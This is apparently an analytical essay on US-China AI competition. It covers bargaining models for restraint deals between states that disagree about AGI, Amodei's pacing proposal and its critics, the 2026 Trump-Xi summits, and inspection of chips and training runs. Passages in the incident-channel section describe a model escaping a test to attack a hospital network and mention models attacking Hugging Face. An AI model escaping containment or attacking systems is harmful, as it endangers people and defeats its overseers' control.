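The AI race also differs from the Manhattan Project in that **private companies build the most advanced AI**. Groves could keep the news about Germany from his scientists, and the Los Alamos intelligence chief forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. AI researchers can resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic. Several companies would have to agree to halt AI development, whereas one president could have ordered the Manhattan Project to stop.

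Finally, **AI may endanger the country that builds it**. The Los Alamos scientists calculated that an atomic explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere, but researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence. Of the four cases, Sverdlovsk comes closest to a weapon harming its makers, and the Soviet response is discouraging, because the government lied about the deaths and continued the programme for more than a decade. But the anthrax killed people in and around one city, and leaders might respond differently to an accident that threatened them.

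These four cases can't show how often a doubting state changes its mind, or how often a race rests on a mistake. In one of them, a demonstration led the doubting state to start a crash programme. Even in a random sample, one case in four would give an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of under 1 percent to about 81 percent. These cases are also famous, and historians would have had much less to write about a disagreement that faded without a bomb, a treaty or a scandal.

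The four cases aren't independent either, since on Walker's account the fear of Germany led to the American bomb, which led to the Soviet one. A different selection of cases would also leave a different impression. In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they helped drive a rapid American build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of these Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. Adding that case would make mistaken alarm look more common, while adding one in which a government ignored a real build-up would make it look less common.

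## Why different expectations can make a restraint bargain easier or harder

Two governments can sometimes make a deal because they disagree about the future. A homeowner who fears floods buys insurance from a company that expects few of them, and each thinks the price is good. A state that believes AGI is near and decisive could compensate a rival that doubts this for holding back, and the rival might think it was giving up very little.

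### A price that suits both sides

Suppose, for illustration, that the believer sees a 40 percent chance that AGI will become possible during the term of an agreement, and would lose 100 if its rival got it. It would pay its rival up to 40 to hold back. The doubter also values getting AGI at 100 but sees only a 5 percent chance of it, so it expects to lose 5 by holding back. It would lose another 3 in ordinary business, since frontier laboratories also sell useful products, which brings its total expected loss to 8. Any payment between 8 and 40 therefore leaves both sides better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 24, each expects to gain 16.

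The gain comes from the disagreement, so it shrinks as the doubter becomes convinced:

| Doubter's estimate of the chance of AGI | Lowest payment it would accept | Room below the believer's limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 8 | 32 |
| **21%** | 24 | 16 |
| **37%** | 40 | 0 |
| **40%** | 43 | None |

A doubter that had accepted a payment of 24 would regret it once its estimate passed 21 percent. Between 21 and 37 percent, the believer could save the deal by paying more. Above 37 percent, payment alone would not work; the believer would have to hold back too. If a rival whose estimate was 40 percent valued the believer's restraint at 10, its price would fall from 43 to 33, and a deal would be possible only if restraint cost the believer less than 7. A believer that feared its own systems might accept those terms.

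The United States could offer China tariff relief, access to markets or computing power in return for restraint. Chinese companies badly want computing power, but it would also help them race if the deal broke down, so tariff relief would be a safer offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that if Washington took a more transactional approach and let American cloud companies rent AI computing power to Chinese customers, the American advantage in computing power would fall from a peak of seven to one in 2027 to either five to one or three to one by 2030, depending on how many chips China made itself.

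The offer could also change the doubter's mind. A government offered 24 for something it values at 8 should wonder what the buyer knows. If the offer raised its estimate above 21 percent, the government would refuse.

### Why a doubter might refuse

A government that sees no danger in AGI has little reason to spend years negotiating a treaty about it, though it can still sign just for the payment offered in return. A government that doubts AGI would bring a decisive win may still fear the technology. In the race models, doubt about a decisive win favours restraint, while doubt about the danger works against it. In its public statements in 2026, Beijing expressed more worry about losing control of AI than hope of a decisive win.

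Suspicion is harder to overcome, because a state that is behind may see a limit on frontier AI as a way to freeze its inferior position. Japan came to see the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty this way, since it allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or America, and Japan gave notice to leave in 1934. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan). The charge has some basis, since Anthropic had urged tighter export controls in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Washington could weaken the suspicion by accepting the first and strictest limits itself, or by letting China reach an agreed level before any limit applied to it.

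The doubter may also refuse to fund inspections or to reveal secrets to inspectors. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance but not enough to threaten the host's security. Inspection works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and neither the army nor the economy depends on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Its huge data centres would be visible from space, and a state could keep its training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI. They concede that inspection would be harder if training were spread over many sites or needed far less computing power.

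They also expect states to tolerate some leaked secrets because a treaty's benefits would be so large. That argument fails for a doubter, which sees only small benefits. In the example, though, the believer could compensate the doubter for the leaks. If inspections exposed secrets worth 10 to the doubter, its price would rise from 8 to 18, still well below 40.

Another objection is that the doubter may leave the agreement as soon as it comes to share the believer's view. The believer can discourage this, for instance by holding a deposit that the doubter would forfeit by leaving. But a deposit of 20 wouldn't deter a state that thought leaving would give it control of the world.

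A doubter that trails in AGI development has less to stop than the leader, so its restraint may be worth little even if it keeps its promise. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that the doubter would get AGI during the agreement, even if AGI proved possible. The believer should then pay at most 4. The doubter's price would fall only to 3.5, because it would still lose 3 in business, leaving a gap of just 0.5 in which to agree on a payment.

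The doubter's promise of restraint is worth more if the believer wants to slow down but fears that its rival will overtake it. The promise would then give the believer the chance to be careful, as well as protection against a Chinese project that might not exist. It would also give the believer some protection if the doubter changed its mind late, provided the agreement still held then.

### Why a deal both sides want can still fail

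In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his answer to the approach of superintelligence. In its example, a state called Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville, in a war over something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, so Strongland expects 70 from war and Weakville expects 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both.

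Fearon found two main reasons why states miss such bargains. One is **private information**. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by misrepresenting them. In the AGI example, the doubter would accept as little as 8 but would rather receive 35. It might announce a large AGI programme just to be compensated for cancelling it. If it bluffed so well that the believer thought it would accept no less than 43, the believer would give up on the deal and race. The believer also has reasons to bluff, and would play down its alarm so as to give 10 rather than 40.

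Private information also affects which rivals accept. Suppose the rival could be a doubter with a price of 8 or a hidden believer with a price of 43. Any offer up to 40 would attract only the doubter, who is less likely to race. The offer might still be worth making, because a rival that turned down an offer of 35 would probably not be a doubter, unless it was holding out for more or suspected a trick.

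The other reason is a **commitment problem**: one or both sides would have an incentive to break the deal later, and nobody could stop them. The doubter may come to share the believer's view and no longer want to hold back. The believer may stop providing what it promised once it is far ahead, and if it reached superintelligence it would no longer need the deal. According to the forum post, commitment problems are the greater danger and add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

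Katzke and Futerman discuss promises of restraint that apply only if the other side also holds back. They doubt that any realistic penalty could enforce such a promise when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on verification instead. If each side can detect the other's cheating in time to respond, neither gains by cheating. Verification works in a trust dilemma, where both sides prefer joint restraint. It works less well when a state that had doubted AGI's importance becomes convinced of its advantages but not its dangers, because that state may prefer winning to joint restraint.

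### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

With a deal so hard to reach, a believer may look for a way to slow down without one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. He did not want to halt training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

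- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, access much like an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks have a precedent in the government supervisors who sometimes work inside them. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
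- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks extra time would be useful with today's models. He argues that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

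Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Bessent puts the lead at three to six months, so a slowdown of a year or two would require China to slow down too.

Rhodium Group concludes that, on Amodei's logic, the United States can pace itself only if it also holds China back, which is an argument for the tightest possible controls. It estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the advantage could be between 5:1 and 17:1, depending on China's chip industry. Controls might therefore give the United States more time in the near term but can't guarantee it for long. Jensen Huang and others who play down recursive self-improvement expect tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to do without American chips.

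Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even a year or two of slowdown would be too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Leavy thinks America could win either by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Pre-release tests and recall powers would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. But the objection about superintelligence assumes that reaching it first would be a victory, and Amodei wants to slow down because superintelligence might be beyond anyone's control.

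It is also unclear what a country would measure if it wanted to slow down by the size of its lead. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more robots or better cyber defences. Even for language models alone, estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones in late 2026 ranged from about two to ten months. A government that slowed down by the longest estimate could accidentally lose its lead.

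In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that the company proposing the slowdown is currently winning. This resembles Beijing's complaint about frozen positions. Anthropic's American competitors did not seem to share that concern. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei within a day. But companies near the front might all gain from rules that slow newcomers.

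In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The controls protect the lead that would make an American slowdown possible. But if Washington will keep them whatever China does, it can't offer to relax them in return for restraint, and Beijing has less to gain from an agreement.

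### Whether to seek a deal before the rival is convinced

A government that believes AGI is near and decisive can secure a deal with the smallest concessions while its rival still doubts this. In the example, the room for a deal shrinks from 32 to zero as the rival's estimate rises from 5 to 37 percent. Inspections are also easier to agree on before either side has a secret project to hide.

The case for waiting is that shared fear would give both sides a lasting reason to comply. Suppose the rival now sees a 40 percent chance of AGI and wants 43 to hold back. If it also thinks there is a 15 percent chance that an AGI it built would escape control and do it 200 in damage, holding back saves it an expected 12. It would then accept 31, which makes a deal possible again. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is already rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month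 pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Most of their evidence comes from Western researchers and the public, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

The worst time to negotiate restraint would be after the rival had come to believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage but before it feared losing control of the technology. Beijing might never pass through that stage if it came to fear losing control first, as *Qiushi*'s warnings suggest it could. But a government that already expects a decisive advantage and waits for its rival to become afraid is betting that the fear will come before the advantage looks too tempting to give up.

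Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. A pause would be better evidence of American sincerity than a written argument, because American companies would give up income. But a suspicious Beijing might still use the time to catch up, and with a lead of a few months, Washington couldn't wait long for an answer.

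Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time applies to slowing down, but a government can negotiate long before it needs to slow down. A government that expects near and decisive AGI could therefore seek an agreement while its rival still doubts this, with the strictest limits starting later. The agreement would have to hold after the rival changed its mind.

### Agreements that survive a change of mind

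**Limits triggered by measured capability** let two governments sign an agreement without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Suppose they agree that once a model can do a month of AI research unaided, neither will use it to build a successor until inspectors approve. The believer gets protection against a capability it expects soon, and the doubter accepts a limit it expects never to apply. The doubter also keeps its ordinary business unless the limit applies, so what it gives up by signing falls from 8 to about 5.

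The weakness is that a model that reached the threshold might also convince the doubter that AGI was near, just when the limit began to restrict what the doubter could do. Inspectors and deposits would need to be in place well before then. Tests would also have to be frequent. At the doubling time METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, so a model could far exceed the threshold before an annual test detected it. Between quarterly tests, task length would grow by about 80 percent.

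Amodei's follow-up essay proposes a domestic version of such a limit. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He welcomes the idea but wants longer waits, and has more confidence in a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap might also suit a government sceptical about AGI, which could still use as many chips as it liked to run AI in factories and hospitals. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from everyday use, and both can happen in the same data centre.

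Review dates let the two sides adjust the payment before one of them leaves. If the doubter's estimate rose from 5 to 30 percent, the minimum payment it would accept would rise to 33, and a review could increase the payment from 24 to, say, 36. Reviews should be frequent, and the old terms should continue while the two sides talk, or each review becomes an easy chance to leave. The notice period also matters. The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 because it wanted a larger missile defence. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than triple in six months, so a state could be much closer to AGI by the time its notice period ended.

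**Staged obligations** reduce what each side can lose by trusting the other. The believer could pay 3 a quarter for two years instead of 24 at once, with each payment made after inspectors confirmed that quarter's restraint. If either side quit early, it would lose the payments or restraint it was still due to receive. The leading country could go first, for example by admitting inspectors to its laboratories, which would make it harder to call the agreement a trap for the country behind.

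A staged agreement works only while both sides expect further stages. If one state thought that three months of unrestricted research would bring it superintelligence, a quarterly payment of 3 would not persuade it to hold back. The strictest limits would therefore have to take effect before AI could advance that quickly, when the state that doubts such an advance might still think them unnecessary.

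## What the two governments have agreed and what limits on frontier AI would need

Presidents Trump and Xi held three summits between May and November 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking, but neither accepted a limit on how capable AI models may become. Most of what they agreed to makes sense whether or not AGI is near. A limit on frontier AI would require much more, including inspections that nobody can yet carry out in full.

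### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The Beijing summit in May was mostly about trade. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard reported that this confirmed what Treasury Secretary Bessent had already said. The two governments therefore didn't disagree about the facts, but the White House apparently didn't consider the AI talks worth publicizing.

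The promise was modest, because the two governments had held one AI dialogue before, in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found that it led to no concrete cooperation. Trust was also low. Ahead of the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

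Trump seemed to expect little from the Washington summit in September. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that both he and China wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, where AI is seventh of eight items. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication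 as soon as possible.

After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account mentions neither (reproduced in Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

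| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **May: AI talks** | Absent from the fact sheet, though Bessent spoke of them | The leaders agreed to a dialogue between governments |
| **September: name of the dialogue** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **September: next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **September: channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
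| **September: terminology** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI | No such agreement in the list |
| **November: guardrails** | Trump said both leaders thought them good | Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for lasting human control |
| **November: military use** | Bessent said humans must be involved | No mention |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both governments probably mean the same incidents, and the difference in terminology matters little for now. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, the term appears only where Trump proposes cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Negotiators would need a definition if they wanted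 to limit superintelligence.

The disagreement about military AI is more serious. Bessent described the rule in two ways in the same interview, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

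Xi's call for lasting human control could cover weapons, so Beijing may well accept Bessent's rule. But the two leaders did not include it in the declaration they signed with Vladimir Putin the same day, which would have been an easy place to write it down. That declaration repeated an old pledge never to fight a nuclear war. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, finds that its only other subjects are UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts.

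### Chip controls and global rules

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing over AI and keeping humans in charge of major military operations. He is right on this narrow point, because a country that keeps an officer in charge of its missiles loses little in the race for better models.

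A limit on frontier models, by contrast, would restrict the competition itself. The new controls also make such a limit harder to negotiate, because they restrict computing power, which is one of the things Washington could offer China in return for restraint. That offer may now matter less to China, since Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it builds up its own chip industry.

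The two governments also disagree about global rules. Trump rejected them in Shenzhen, while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry described the dialogue with Washington as part of a wider relationship of "strategic stability".

Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Beijing wanted to base it in that city. Its stated aims include coordinating rules and helping poorer countries to use AI. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China could want such an organisation even if it doubted that AGI was near, because the organisation would spread Chinese technology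 and win China influence.

The UN wants to move faster, and on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A UN framework could define which incidents countries should report and what inspectors may see. But it would do little to restrain the leading laboratories if the United States stayed out, as Trump's position suggests it would.

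### Which measures need a shared view of AGI

The two governments can use the incident channel without agreeing about AGI. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and attacks a Chinese hospital network, much as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. In a quick call, American officials could identify the model, explain that the attack was an accident and help the hospital stop it. Both governments would want such a call even if they thought AI would never get much better than it is now.

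A government could order an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident, so any government reporting an accident would need to support its explanation with evidence, such as the model's activity logs. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

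The two governments haven't publicly defined an incident either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific and required each country to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

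Rules on nuclear weapons need even less agreement about the future. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, not as a trade, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Brookings suggests this as a model for the new dialogue. That model should work for any rule that a government would follow even if its rival didn't.

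| Measure | What each government has to believe | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | A rival could mistake an AI accident for an attack | Both governments agreed to set it up |
| **Human control of nuclear weapons** | A computer should not be able to start a nuclear war | Both affirmed it in 2024 |
| **Human involvement in major military action** | Commanders should stay in charge of their weapons | Only the American side has announced it |
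| **Cooperation against misuse** | Today's models already help criminals or terrorists | Xi proposed it in September |
| **Cap on large training runs** | Future models could be dangerous enough to justify the lost business | No agreement |
| **Limit on AI-run research** | AI that improves AI could outrun human control | No agreement |

Xi's proposal to guard against "misuse or malicious use" appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

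Under the last two measures in the table, a government that doubts AGI would give up useful products to avoid a danger it doesn't expect. It might still accept these measures in return for payment, or agree to a limit that applies only once models reach a certain level of ability. Either arrangement depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

### What inspectors would have to check

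*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states could verify them. It notes that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. A limit on frontier AI would require inspectors to track chips, data centres, training runs and AI-run research.

Chips are the easiest place to start, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare factory output with sales records and then count the chips in declared data centres. But if a country had 2 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, 100,000 would still be missing. If each missing chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and a hidden project used 40 percent of that capacity, the project could do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.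 That is more than three times the level at which President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required American companies to report a training run.

Very large data centres are hard to hide. A single cluster of 100,000 chips, drawing about 140 megawatts, would show up in satellite images. Ten sites of 14 megawatts would look much more ordinary, though splitting a training run among them would make it slower and harder to manage. Satellite images also can't show what a data centre is computing.

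Inspectors would therefore need evidence of **training runs**, the computations that produce new models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained each model, and inspectors would check that the snapshots match the records.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen chips was part of it would be:

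1 − 0.99^n

If a training run used 1 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. This holds whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If the run used only 0.1 percent of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. But random checks work only if the country has declared all its chips and can't fake the snapshots that inspectors examine.

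A fixed cap on the size of training runs would also weaken over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after two years to keep the same effect, and it would have to fall faster if AI sped up research on algorithms.

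**AI-run research** is the hardest of the four to check. Thousands of copies of a model might be writing software for banks or looking for a better way to train their successor, and the chips would look equally busy. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the instructions and results, which include the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Modern training makes checking harder still, because a model can learn by attempting huge numbers of problems, which resembles ordinary use.

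METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn something about AI-run research if a company gives them internal data. But an agreement capping the speed-up at 1.5 times would need a more precise estimate than METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes both compliance and a clear breach. METR also worked with a willing American company, which is much easier than sending Chinese inspectors into Anthropic or American ones into DeepSeek.

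### What is feasible now and what a doubter would refuse

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, divide the methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without its rival's permission, but it needs that permission to inspect chip factories, data centres and laboratories. Other methods need chips that can report their location or how their owners use them.

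States can use the methods in the first group today, and inspections could begin soon after two governments agreed on the rules. Together, these methods could probably detect a very large new data centre and confirm much of what a country declared about its chips. They would be much less reliable at detecting a smaller hidden cluster, and they couldn't show whether a known data centre was training a forbidden model or running permitted ones.

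Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about closing that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the equipment.

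A government that doubts AGI would accept some of these methods much more readily than others. It can't stop a rival's satellites from observing it, and declaring its largest data centres would reveal little because the rival can already see most of them. It might also agree to report very large training runs if its companies had few planned.

Devices inside chips would meet far more resistance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. A device that reports to inspectors could also report to spies or let a rival switch off the chip. China would probably want a say in the device's design or want to make its own, and the United States would then have to trust Chinese hardware.

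Inspections of Chinese chip factories could be just as difficult. Washington could also use an accurate count of China's chips to see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. Beijing would have good reason to refuse inspections if it expected the controls to continue whatever it agreed to.

China's emphasis on spreading AI through its economy would also make inspection harder. If chips run in hospitals, factories and government offices, inspectors would have to visit many more places and might see sensitive records. Very small sites could be exempt, but a country could then hide chips by spreading them across such sites. A country that concentrates its chips in a few frontier laboratories would have fewer sites to inspect, though each would hold more valuable secrets.

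A realistic first agreement might therefore require only that each country declare its largest data centres and give advance notice of its largest training runs. This would give both countries practice at checking each other's claims, but it would not slow AI-run research or stop a country determined to cheat.

### Why the two governments agreed to anything

In a bargain based on different beliefs, a state convinced that AGI is near and decisive would offer a doubtful one something in return for holding back. Nothing in the summit results looks like that. The September tariff arrangement covered $30 billion of goods in each direction, and neither government tied it to restraint on AI. The leaders' positions also did not fit the usual contrast between a convinced United States and a doubtful China. Xi asked for stronger safeguards, while Trump resisted binding rules.

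Converging beliefs explain somewhat more. The American fact sheet left out AI in May but included it in September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for slower development. By November, Trump had moved from dismissing the dangers to accepting some guardrails, and *Qiushi* had warned of an "intelligence explosion" three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But in September the two governments agreed on a way to handle incidents, which today's models already cause, so the agreement isn't evidence that they share a view of when AGI will arrive or what the winner would gain.

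Each side also took the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If the two governments shared a fear of AI, one might expect at least some people on each side to recognize that fear in the other.

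Trade diplomacy explains the meetings best. The Heritage Foundation (2026) says both sides put preserving their economic truce first in May. In CSIS's view (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026), Beijing wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes September's AI talks as part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent worked to create the incident channel during the same round of meetings. Leaders who wanted to show progress could easily agree to a dialogue and a phone line.

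Trade alone doesn't explain why the leaders chose an AI incident channel, since they could have announced more coal or soybean purchases instead. Most likely, trade brought them together and the summer's accidents gave them something useful to agree on. Differences over AGI may have made the talks easier by keeping frontier limits off the agenda, but there is no sign that either government used those differences to strike a bargain.

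*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the truce lapsed but officials still staffed the incident channel and agreed on what to report, that would be good evidence that both governments want the channel for its own sake. If tariff talks went well while the channel remained undefined, it would look much more like a by-product of trade diplomacy.
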